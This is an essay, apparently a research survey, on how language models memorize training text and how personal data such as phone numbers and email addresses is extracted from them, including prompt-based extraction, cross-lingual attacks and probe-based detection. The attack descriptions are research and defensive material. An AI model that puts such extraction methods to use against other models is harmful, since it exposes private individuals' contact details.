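# Whether Language Models Should Be Trained to Recognize and Resist Extraction of Their Training Data

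## What language models memorize and how it comes out

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. The trained model can reproduce some of that writing word for word, including real people's names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Users can sometimes extract this material deliberately. Developers can respond by cleaning the data before training, removing the material from the weights afterwards, or checking the model's outputs with a separate program. They can also train the model to recognize and refuse attempts to extract its training data. Whether they should depends on how well such training holds up against people trying to defeat it, and on what it adds to protections that don't rely on the model's judgement.

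### How text gets into the weights

Models process text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of one. At each step of training, the procedure feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that in fact came next, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token becomes more likely. The finished model's probability for a whole passage x₁ … x_L after a prompt p is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens:

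P(x₁ … x_L | p) = P(x₁ | p) × P(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × P(x_L | p, x₁ … x_{L−1})

The probability that a model recites a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so reciting a long passage reliably requires near-certainty at every step. A model that gives each correct token a 90 percent chance will produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 200 tries. At 99 percent per token, it will succeed about three times in five.

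The training objective does not distinguish a rule of grammar from somebody's phone number. Most text is partly predictable, so a model can reduce its error by learning general patterns of language, without storing a particular document. The digits of a phone number follow no such pattern, so the model can make them more likely only by encoding something specific to that number. Usually this does not happen to any useful degree, because the number appears once among trillions of tokens and later updates to the weights weaken whatever was encoded. If the number appears repeatedly, the model may retain it.

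Web crawlers collect whatever is public, which unintentionally includes personal data, as *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten training corpora, estimated that the web corpus C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers, and that RedPajama, another web corpus, contains 35.2 million email addresses and 70.2 million phone numbers. The estimates come from pattern matching, but at least 92 percent of matches were correct in hand checks of a hundred for each figure. Some later corpora mask some of this data. The pipeline behind FineWeb-2, a collection of about 5 billion web documents, anonymizes email addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers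 used that corpus.

A script can find email addresses by their fixed format, but information without one, such as a sentence mentioning somebody's illness, takes a trained classifier to find. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* reports that Japanese law restricts the use of the data needed to train such a classifier, so no public dataset of it exists.

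### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Part of the legal dispute over language models arises because people use "memorized" loosely. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over near-verbatim copies of its articles in model outputs, OpenAI called the newspaper's prompting misuse. On that view, the copying happens when somebody types a prompt, and the model is a neutral tool. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argued that this misdescribes how the models work, and distinguished three things that people had been calling memorization.

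A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. Extraction happens when a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy by prompting it. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it.

Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation shows that the model had memorized the text. But a model that never recites text may still hold it in its weights, because memorization happens during training, on what Cooper and Grimmelmann call the back end. Extraction and regurgitation happen on the front end and depend on a particular prompt. Training a model to decline also acts on the front end, and may leave the memorized text in the weights.

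Copyright is about copied wording, but for personal data, memorization has to include facts as well, because a home address does its owner as much harm in a new sentence as in the original one. Models do memorize facts and not only exact wording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models on varied paraphrases of synthetic biographies and could still recover the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, their larger model recovered details from the person's name alone more accurately after training on paraphrases than on one fixed wording.

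### Two tests for a memorized string

Nobody can yet read memorized text from a model's weights, so researchers measure memorization through the model's outputs. In this section, Gen(p) is what a model generates from a prompt p, and [p‖x] is a training text with prefix p and suffix x.

A suffix is discoverably memorized if the model outputs it exactly when given the prefix that precedes it in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example. Suppose the training data contain the line "My phone number is 555-6789". The tester gives the model "My phone number is" and uses greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its most likely token at every step. If the model outputs "555-6789", it has memorized the number.

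*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) adds a definition closer to a real attack. A training string x is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x. Discoverable memorization is a measure for auditors, who already have the training documents, and it gives something like an upper limit on what an attacker could extract. An outsider who knows the exact words before a phone number has quite possibly already found the page with the number on it.

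Either test can count a good guess as memorization. Any competent model will continue a list of weekdays, whatever documents it was trained on. To guard against this, Nasr and colleagues checked news articles written after their largest training sets came out. Apart from direct quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Fifty tokens is now the usual minimum in the field. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) puts this at about 37 words. In the corpus that Carlini and colleagues used, which mixes prose with code, 50 tokens came to about 25 words.

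### From GPT-2 to the open models

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues were the first to extract real personal data from a large language model. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, they generated text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages, and checked suspicious passages by hand. They confirmed about 600 memorized examples, of which 46 contained the names of individuals and 32 contained contact details such as a phone number or a social media handle. The researchers did not consider the leak severe, because the training data were public. But some of the text had since disappeared from the internet, and GPT-2 was now the main place to find it. The model had also memorized a long random identifier that appeared in only one training document.

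Six hundred examples from 40 gigabytes of text is very few, but it was unclear whether the model had memorized little or the researchers had found little of what it memorized. Carlini and colleagues investigated this as an auditor would, with access to the training data. They took GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (weights), and prompted each model with the beginnings of passages from the Pile, the public 825-gigabyte corpus the family was trained on. They counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. They found three log-linear relationships, meaning that multiplying the cause by a fixed factor adds a roughly constant amount to the effect.

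A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that a model could complete, with an almost perfect fit (R² of 99.8 percent). The largest GPT-Neo has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, which corresponds to an increase of about 32 points. The share rose in a similar way with repetition, across passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the Pile. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but they did complete some. Longer prompts also increased the share. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450.

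These percentages are high because the researchers filled the sample with repeated text. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile as a whole. They also ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which was trained on different data, to see how many a competent model could complete without training on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. The GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, and memorization accounts for the difference.

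That left a gap between the 600 examples that the 2020 attack had found and the 1 percent that an audit implied. Nasr and colleagues closed most of it by showing that the attack had worked far better than anyone could verify by hand. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models, without using the training data to write the prompts, and then searched the public training sets for every 50-token string in the output. Between 0.16 percent (GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters) and 1.44 percent (RedPajama, 7 billion) of the output tokens were memorized text. These percentages measure how much of the output was memorized, not how much of the corpus the model had memorized. Because a model could score high by repeating a single licence notice, they also counted distinct memorized strings and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million per model. Generating 500 times more text from the largest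 GPT-Neo brought the count above 30 million.

Their results count against removing duplicates from the training data as an easy remedy. The Pythia family comes in an ordinary version and one whose developers had deduplicated the training data, and the deduplicated version did not leak less. At 1.4 billion parameters, its rate was 0.58 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for the ordinary version. Perhaps many strings still recur across different documents after repeated documents are removed.

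### Why some strings stay

It is hard to tell from existing models what causes memorization, because strings that occur often are frequently also simple. To separate these factors, Wei and colleagues inserted biographies, book passages and other texts at random into a training corpus, between 1 and 256 times each, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a text was repeated relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies led to less memorization in the larger one. The final model no longer retained texts that occurred only in the first quarter of training, while texts confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

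Extracting details from their biographies also depended heavily on what the attacker already had. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a person's biography and the prompt included most of it, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied the missing details with close to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell steeply when the prompt gave only the person's name.

Near-duplicates also add to memorization, and models more easily memorize text with lower entropy (roughly, simpler and more regular text), according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Models also memorize some strings that have few copies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) calls memorized sequences "recollected" if they occur at most five times in the training data and "recited" if they occur more often. Some memorization seems to depend on chance, since Chen, Han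 and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found rare sequences that models had memorized and common ones that they had not.

How much a model memorizes depends partly on its developers' choices. Chen and colleagues tested 20 open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Memorization still grows log-linearly with size within a family, but rates differ between families by as much as a hundredfold. StarCoder, trained only on code, completed nearly 10 percent of its sampled sequences, though some of these may be predictable boilerplate because the test requires only 32 tokens. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training corpus. The developers of Apertus, another open family, changed the training objective to skip selected tokens. *Apertus* (2025)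 reports that recall of planted book passages then stayed at baseline however often the passages occurred, even at 70 billion parameters.

The position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that verbatim regurgitation of pretraining data is overrated as a privacy threat, especially for text that appears in the data fewer than four times. That seems right for a typical sentence on the web, but contact details recur in email signatures, staff pages and copied directories. A single document can also repeat a string many times, so the number of documents containing it is a poor guide to the risk.

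### Newer measurements

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a model reproduces text because it is predictable rather than memorized. The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to contain older text. With 10-token continuations, it reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent calculated from the later passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction would have occurred without any memorization. Email addresses and phone numbers are much closer to 10 tokens long than to 50. A match alone is therefore weak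 evidence that a model memorized personal data, and a sound test has to include comparable strings from outside the training set.

Cooper and colleagues also found much memorized text that no one could realistically extract. If a model produces a string with probability q on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* was likelier than anything in a newer book by the same author that the model could not have had in training, which is strong evidence of memorization. Yet only 12.3 percent of the novel would come out word for word, with 95 percent probability, within 100,000 tries. At q = 10⁻²¹, a value that still counted as evidence of memorization, reaching that probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries. They therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that is both likelier than the comparison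 text and obtainable within a realistic number of tries.

Measurements on personal data are rarer. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter next-token model for one pass over the Enron emails, a public archive of an energy company's correspondence. They prompted it with the 100 tokens that preceded each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. The model had at least an even chance of producing the exact string within 10,000 tries for 213 of the addresses, about 7 percent, and for 5 of the phone numbers. These conditions favour the attacker, who has the true context and many tries, but the model is small and was trained on the emails only once. Guessing may explain some of the gap between the two counts, since a company email address can often be inferred from its owner's name, while a phone number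 can't.

### What developers can do about it

Most of the models in these measurements are base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token. The models that the public uses have also been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller dataset. Alignment training is a form of fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions, respond like a chat assistant and refuse certain requests. Nasr and colleagues mention that GPT-4's refusal training already covered requests related to training data extraction. They measured very little memorized text in ChatGPT's ordinary output, but then found a way to make it recite text it had memorized.

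Unlearning changes a model's weights and aims to make it behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. System-level measures don't rely on the model's judgement. They include data cleaning, output filters, query limits, monitoring, and training with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any single record. One of the simplest is to limit prompt length, which Carlini and colleagues suggested because long prompts extract much more training data.

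Developers use fine-tuning to teach models restraint, but anyone with access to a model's weights, or to a fine-tuning service for it, can train it further. Cooper considers it well established that such training can make a model output previously memorized text again.

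## When an answer about a person is a leak

A user who gets a phone number from a chatbot can't tell where it came from. In 2025, somebody asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). According to the news report *Meta AI says man’s number is a company helpline*, Meta answered that the number was on a public website and had the same first five digits as the company's helpline. The assistant may have memorized the number from that website, or it may have begun the helpline's number correctly and filled in digits that happened to match somebody's number. The owner gets the same unwanted calls either way, but removing the website from the training data would help only if the assistant had memorized the number.

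### Recall, guess, inference and lookup

A model can produce a true fact about a person in four ways. It can recall the fact from its weights, if training stored it there. It can guess correctly from a general pattern, such as by joining a name to a company's usual email format. It can infer the fact from clues in a text that someone supplies. Or it can look the fact up with a search tool.

If the developer had deleted every mention of a fact before training, the model could not recall it but could still guess it, infer it or look it up. Data cleaning, unlearning and differential privacy limit what a model retains from particular records, so they reduce recall but do little to prevent guessing, inference or lookup.

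When a model guesses an email address, there is no memorized record to delete. The guess relies on ordinary knowledge of how companies format addresses, which no developer would want to remove. A model that doesn't make up contact details can help, as can a filter that withholds any text that looks like them.

When a model infers something about a person, the clues are in the prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. Writers can guard against such inferences by disclosing less, and developers can do so by training models to decline to profile people.

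Lookup depends on what is online. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a few public details, typically a name and an affiliation, and searches the web for more. It assembled profiles with over 90 percent factual accuracy, each within ten minutes and for less than $3. Unlearning can't remove information outside the model, so Chen and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as publishers stripping metadata and making pages harder to link. Their agent combines lookup with inference. In one example, it identifies an anonymous poster from a city, a remark about a first accepted paper and the conference's public list of papers.

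Training a model to withhold personal information could in principle prevent more than leaks of its training data. A model that declines to give out a private phone number protects its owner whether the model would have recalled the number, guessed it or found it online.

### How much apparent leakage is guessing

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile and prompted models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly, including about a fifth of the email addresses. The test did not control for guessing, so the count may include email addresses that the model composed from a name and an employer in the prompt.

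Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that a match should count as evidence of memorization only if the prompt did not already give most of the answer away. They measure this with an overlap score for a target string s and a prompt p:

c(s, p) = (length of the longest run of characters that s and p share) / (length of s)

They calculate it after converting both to lower case and removing punctuation. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits. For email addresses, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, ignore endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length.

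Suppose the prompt is "The email of Jane Doe is" and the invented address is jane.doe@example.com. The prompt contains all of "janedoe", which scores 1, but shares only single letters with "example", which scores 1/7. The average is 0.57. If the address is jane.doe@gmail.com, the score rises to 0.92, because "email" in the prompt contains four of the five letters of "gmail".

Luo and colleagues then calculate the hit rate, the share of strings a model reproduces exactly, using only cases whose overlap is below a chosen threshold. A model that has memorized personal data should still score some hits when the threshold is low.

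They applied this to three multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on the public web corpus mC4. From that corpus they collected about 48,800 records in 32 languages, each with a name, an email address and a phone number. They ran four kinds of test:

- Verbatim completion: the prompt is the 100 tokens that preceded the string in the training data.
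- Association: the prompt gives the person's name, sometimes with one other contact detail, and asks for the missing one.
- Cue-free generation: the prompt asks for a list of email addresses or phone numbers and names nobody. Luo and colleagues call what comes out "extractable" memorization, a narrower use of the word than Nasr and colleagues' definition.
- Membership inference: a statistical method tries to tell, from the model's probabilities, whether a passage was in the training data.

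In verbatim completion, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08 percent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 percent). The average overlap with the prompt was 0.90 for correct email addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When the researchers kept only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to nearly zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. A handful of hits, including a Belarusian email address that had no overlap with its prompt, did not fit the pattern and look like real recall.

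Association produced even less. Across six prompt templates, the largest model recovered email addresses in 0.06 percent of attempts, and about four fifths of those it recovered were Gmail addresses that closely followed the person's name. In languages with non-Latin scripts, the model succeeded only when the name was in Latin letters. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and each one's digits already appeared in the email address in the prompt.

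The most convincing evidence comes from another 16,826 records whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model recovered these addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. Memorization can't explain a correct answer about an address the model never saw.

The eight membership inference methods did little better than chance, mostly scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. The results of cue-free generation are harder to interpret. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, which were under 0.3 percent of what it generated, and Luo and colleagues consider this negligible. They don't compare the phone count with how many real numbers random digits in the right format would match, so it could reflect chance, memorization or both.

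Luo and colleagues conclude that guessing explains earlier reports of leakage better than memorization does. That seems right for the models they tested, but the largest of these has 13 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more. Their method also excludes every address that resembles its owner's name, including any that the model had memorized.

### Extraction in another language

A second 2026 study, *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, by Nazare, Profico and colleagues, reports much more leakage. The researchers took English web pages from the Pile containing 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. They translated the 200 tokens before each one into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and prompted seven models with the translations. To check whether the models had trained on the translations,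 they searched the web for 200 samples of each data type and found no matches. They also paraphrased the prompts.

The table shows how many strings four of the model and data combinations reproduced exactly.

| Model and data | English original | English paraphrase | French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, emails | 328 | 123 | 210 |
| GPT-J 6B, emails | 726 | 226 | 121 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, phone numbers | 388 | 34 | 111 |
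| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 50 | 18 |

Models also reveal personal data from English pages when prompted in other languages. Qwen and Llama, which had substantial multilingual training, reveal more of it than GPT-J, which is mainly an English model. Nazare and colleagues attribute this to internal representations shared across languages. In the middle layers of the multilingual models, a translated prompt usually resembled the English original more closely than an English paraphrase did. German phone numbers were an exception.

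Both studies found that phone numbers are harder to extract than email addresses, and that success depends heavily on the contents of the prompt. They differ on what a match proves. Nazare and colleagues count every exact match as leaked memory and don't control for names in the prompt. French, German, Italian and Spanish all use the Latin alphabet, so a name or a company's web address stays the same in translation and is just as useful for guessing. A model that reads Italian well will also guess better from an Italian prompt, which could explain part of the advantage of multilingual models.

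Their paraphrases are nevertheless evidence of recall. The instructions for paraphrasing required names, web addresses and phone numbers to stay exactly as they were, so most of the hints should have survived. Yet email matches from English paraphrases fell to between 23 and 42 percent of the original count, depending on the model, and phone number matches to about a tenth. If the models had mostly been guessing from names, rewording the rest should have mattered much less. (It may have mattered somewhat, because the paraphrases also changed the order in which names and details appeared.)

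The choice of records also matters. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, where it completed 0.95 percent of the addresses, compared with 15 percent on the web pages that Nazare and colleagues used. Websites often repeat their contact details on every page, which may account for some of the difference. Calculating the overlap score for the web-page matches would show how much of the remaining difference is due to guessing.

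### Controls for guessing

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) combine three controls in a test on Enron email addresses. They discard every address that follows from the owner's name by one of six common patterns, such as first.last or an initial plus the surname, and draw 200 targets from the rest. They add 100 decoys, invented people with invented Enron addresses that appear nowhere in the corpus. Any decoy address the model produces must be a guess, so the share of decoys it gets "right" indicates how often guessing succeeds. Finally, when they ask a model to list any addresses it knows, they check each one against the corpus to separate real addresses from fabricated ones.

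None of these controls is enough on its own. A list of patterns will miss some addresses, such as those built from a nickname. Checking against the corpus catches fabricated addresses, but it can't distinguish a correct guess at a real employee's address from a memorized one, because both appear in the corpus.

Decoys work only if they are as easy to guess as the targets. These decoys combine a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which a model would almost never guess. A score of zero on them is therefore little evidence that the real addresses were hard to guess. Real addresses from outside the training data, like those that Luo and colleagues used, make a better comparison because they follow the same conventions as the targets. Still, with the obvious patterns removed, models of up to 671 billion parameters produced some of the real addresses, even before the reinforcement learning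 that the study examines. Guessing is thus unlikely to explain all leakage from large models.

### Four hard cases

A model can recall a fact about a person from its training data without leaking it. Chen and colleagues use the theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the flow of information in ways appropriate to its setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it was shared. An answer, then, leaks training data if the model recalled the fact and passing it on breaks the terms on which the person or a publisher shared it.

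An email address of the form first.last at a well-known company is normally a guess, not a leak of training data. The model may also have memorized the address, but it would give the same answer if it hadn't, so unlearning it would achieve nothing. Anyone who knows the company's format could work out the address without a model. The answer could still reveal something if the user didn't know that the person worked there, but then the sensitive fact is the employment, which the model may have recalled.

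A model asked for a celebrity's birthplace almost certainly recalls it from many documents. The birthplace is personal data under EU law, which covers any information about an identifiable person. Giving it is still not a leak, because anyone can read it in encyclopedias and interviews. A refusal benchmark that marked this answer as a failure would reward models for being useless as reference works.

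The most contested case is a private person's phone number that is on one public page. If the model recalled the number, the answer is a leak of training data, even though the page is public. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) points out that phone books once listed the numbers and addresses of nearly everyone in a city, and that people considered this normal. If those listings were harmless, it is not obvious why a chatbot's answer should count as a leak. But somebody who puts a number on a club's website for its members has not agreed to its circulation among strangers, and under contextual integrity this difference in audience is decisive. The number also stays in the weights even if the owner has the page taken down.

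If a search tool found the number, the model has leaked nothing from its training data, although the number's owner may be just as unhappy. In that case, taking the page down solves the problem once the search index updates. Models rarely memorize text that appears only a few times in their training data, so when a chatbot with web access correctly gives a number that appears on only one page, it probably looked the number up.

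An attribute inferred from someone's writing style isn't a leak of training data. Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth. The best model's first answer was right about 85 percent of the time. The researchers checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. The models could still infer many attributes after anonymization software removed the obvious identifiers, because regional slang and turns of phrase remained.

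Inferring personal details from a person's writing can do more harm than leaking their email address, since location, gender and date of birth together are enough to uniquely identify half of the US population. Because the user supplies the text and asks only for an analysis of it, a model trained to spot requests for its training data would have no reason to refuse.

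## Whether a model can recognize extraction

To resist extraction, a model has to detect it. It could recognize from the prompt that the user wants memorized data, or recognize that its own output is memorized. Developers can train a model to refuse such prompts using examples, without knowing how it works inside. Recognizing memorized output requires an internal signal that distinguishes recall from ordinary prediction, and most of the research is about whether such a signal exists.

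### The request and the text

Some extraction requests are easy to recognize because the user states the aim, as when someone asks for a stranger's home address. A model can learn to refuse these as it learns to refuse other requests. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that chat models often refused direct requests for passages from copyrighted books.

Suppose a user pastes half of an old club newsletter and asks the model to complete it. This is an ordinary editing request, and the user may not know that the newsletter was in the training data. If the model memorized it, the completion may include the secretary's real phone number. An attacker could send the same prompt, so a model that relies only on the prompt has to refuse both users or help both.

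Models also recite training text when they are given none. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) scores this tendency relative to a setting in which the prompt contains the beginning of a training document. For recited passages of at least 50 tokens, a model called Comma scored 0.07 on generic prompts, 0.13 on more specific ones and 0.57 with no prompt at all, when there was no request for it to recognize.

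Whether the weights hold a phone number doesn't depend on who is asking or why. A detector that reads the model's state as the model writes would therefore respond in the same way to the editor and the attacker. It would also respond in the same way if the attacker had translated the prompt. Nazare and colleagues found that translated prompts still draw out personal data.

But such a detector can't distinguish harmful recitation from harmless recitation. A model should recite the Gettysburg Address when a student asks for it, so something else has to determine whether the memorized text is private. The detector would also miss private facts that the model guesses, infers or looks up, though recognizing the request can help with those.

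A model also has to detect recitation early enough to stop it. If it detects that it is reciting a novel halfway through the first page, it can still avoid outputting most of the book. But a phone number is only about ten tokens long, and the model may output most of it before the detector responds.

### What a probe can read

As a model processes each token, its layers compute thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is recalling the next token from memory. Confidence alone is a poor indicator of recall, because models are also confident when they predict stock phrases and obvious patterns.

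In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) looked for a better signal in Pythia 1B. Slonski took 100 texts that the model had memorized, including speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes, and matched each with a text of similar style that it had not memorized. Slonski then labelled 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorized. A single activation in the tenth layer separated the two groups with 99 percent accuracy. Slonski chose that activation because it separated such tokens well, so the figure may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

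The study then used a similar activation to label a much larger corpus automatically and trained probes on a million memorized tokens and a million others. The probes reached 99.9 percent accuracy. That figure partly reflects their agreement with the activation that supplied the labels, but their accuracy stayed near 100 percent on a balanced set of memorized and unmemorized texts of the same kinds.

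Even a probe with 99 percent accuracy produces many false alarms when memorized text is rare. Nasr and colleagues found that roughly 1 percent of the output of open models was memorized. In 10,000 tokens of such output, a probe that correctly classifies 99 percent of both memorized and other tokens would flag 99 of the 100 memorized tokens and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so half of its alarms would be false. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about one alarm in eleven would be false.

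The errors Slonski examined are a bigger problem for personal data. The probe marked some sequences as memorized even though the model predicted them badly, and Slonski read 1,000 of these. In 79 percent, the model had memorized most of the sequence but was wrong about a few tokens, often because a website had reused a template and changed only the names and details. Another 18 percent were calls to action and disclaimers that the model had not really memorized. So the probe might flag the boilerplate on every page of a staff directory, whether or not the model has memorized the phone numbers.

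The method also skips any token that completes a word, because models predict those tokens by a different mechanism. An email address is one long string without spaces, so the method might skip much of it. Slonski tested famous and widely copied texts, not contact details, and says the method mainly detects verbatim memorization.

A probe might succeed by learning only what famous texts look like. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested for this by training a probe on several memorized texts and then trying it on one the probe had never seen. They paired each memorized text with a paraphrase in the same style. To measure how much of the probe's success came from wording alone, they repeated the test with two sets of paraphrases the model had not memorized and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the original accuracy.

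The difference, averaged over layers, was 35 percentage points in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral-7B. Something about memorization therefore carries over from one text to another. But part of the effect has nothing to do with memory. In an untrained version of the small Pythia model, with random weights, the difference was still 19 points, compared with 32 in the trained model on the same texts. The difference in the untrained model was largest in the first layer and gone by the last, while in the trained model it peaked in the middle at 64 points. These texts were also licences and web boilerplate.

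In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama 2 70B had strayed from its instructions, a sustained rise in its uncertainty about the next token preceded the recitation of training text. They do not consider this rise sufficient for recitation, since a model can be uncertain without reciting anything. The warning sign may also be missing when a prompt contains the true beginning of a memorized page, because the model can then continue confidently.

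Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, traced which connections inside a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model matter for starting a recitation and which for continuing it. They used 4,047 Wikipedia passages for which the model could reproduce the second half perfectly when given the first. No more than 5 percent of the connections were enough to account for either behaviour. The connections that start a recitation can also continue it, but those that only continue one can't start it. A detector built from the middle of long recitations might therefore miss the beginning, which is most of a short recitation such as a phone number. But the connections that prevent recitation also worked on other kinds of text, including code and the Enron emails.

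### Correcting only the flagged tokens

If a probe can find the tokens that a model is recalling, developers can try to disturb the model at those tokens and leave it alone elsewhere. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, built such a system. To locate recall, they compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question, often an early checkpoint of the same model. For each token xₜ, they calculate

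ωₜ = log P(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log P_ref(xₜ | earlier tokens)

The paper's example is the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models give "is" a similarly high probability after "phone number", so ω is close to zero there. Only a model trained on the number gives its digits a high probability. If that model gives a digit a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, ω is about 2.2.

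This comparison works much better than confidence. In one test on predictable text that the model had not trained on, a confidence threshold that caught 90 percent of memorized cases wrongly flagged 16.5 percent of the rest, while the threshold on ω wrongly flagged none. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of tokens accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total positive signal. A high ω at a single token can still reflect legitimate learning, since the reference model knows less in general.

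The reference model is needed only for calibration. Zhang and colleagues use ω to find a direction u in the model's activations that responds to recall, and a direction v along which a push makes the recalled token less likely. When the finished system generates text, it checks the activations h at every token. In the basic version, if the size of u·h exceeds a threshold, the system replaces h with

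h′ = h − β(u·h)v

where β sets the strength of the correction. The threshold is usually set so that about 10 percent of tokens in a calibration text exceed it. The model's weights stay as they were.

Pythia-6.9B recited 89 percent of the test sequences exactly before the correction and 7 percent after it. But the correction also made the model considerably worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by half.

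The probe also fires on harmless text. Zhang and colleagues ran Pythia-2.8B on 480 sequences it had memorized and 1,174 random ones that it did not recall verbatim. Without correction, the model recited the first 20 tokens of 66.5 percent of the memorized sequences. They also tried waiting for two or three signals in a row before correcting.

| Signals in a row before correcting | Memorized sequences in which the probe fired | Harmless sequences in which the probe fired | Memorized sequences still recited |
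|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 78.4% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 49.7% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 31.5% | 22.1% |

False alarms matter less for small corrections than they would for refusals, because one false alarm in a long answer may change only a word. A model that refused if the probe fired even once would refuse to finish more than three quarters of the harmless sequences. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on maths problems, the single-signal probe fired in every sequence, memorized or not, and about a fifth of the answers that had been correct became wrong.

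Zhang and colleagues also tested personal data by adding 100 invented records, each with a name, email address, phone number and account number, to the maths training set and asking the fine-tuned model for them. With three copies of each record, the model reproduced 77 percent of them in full. A strong correction reduced this to 1 percent, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 61 to 22 percent. With eight copies, the model reproduced every record in full. The correction reduced this to 84 percent, but the model still gave every email address.

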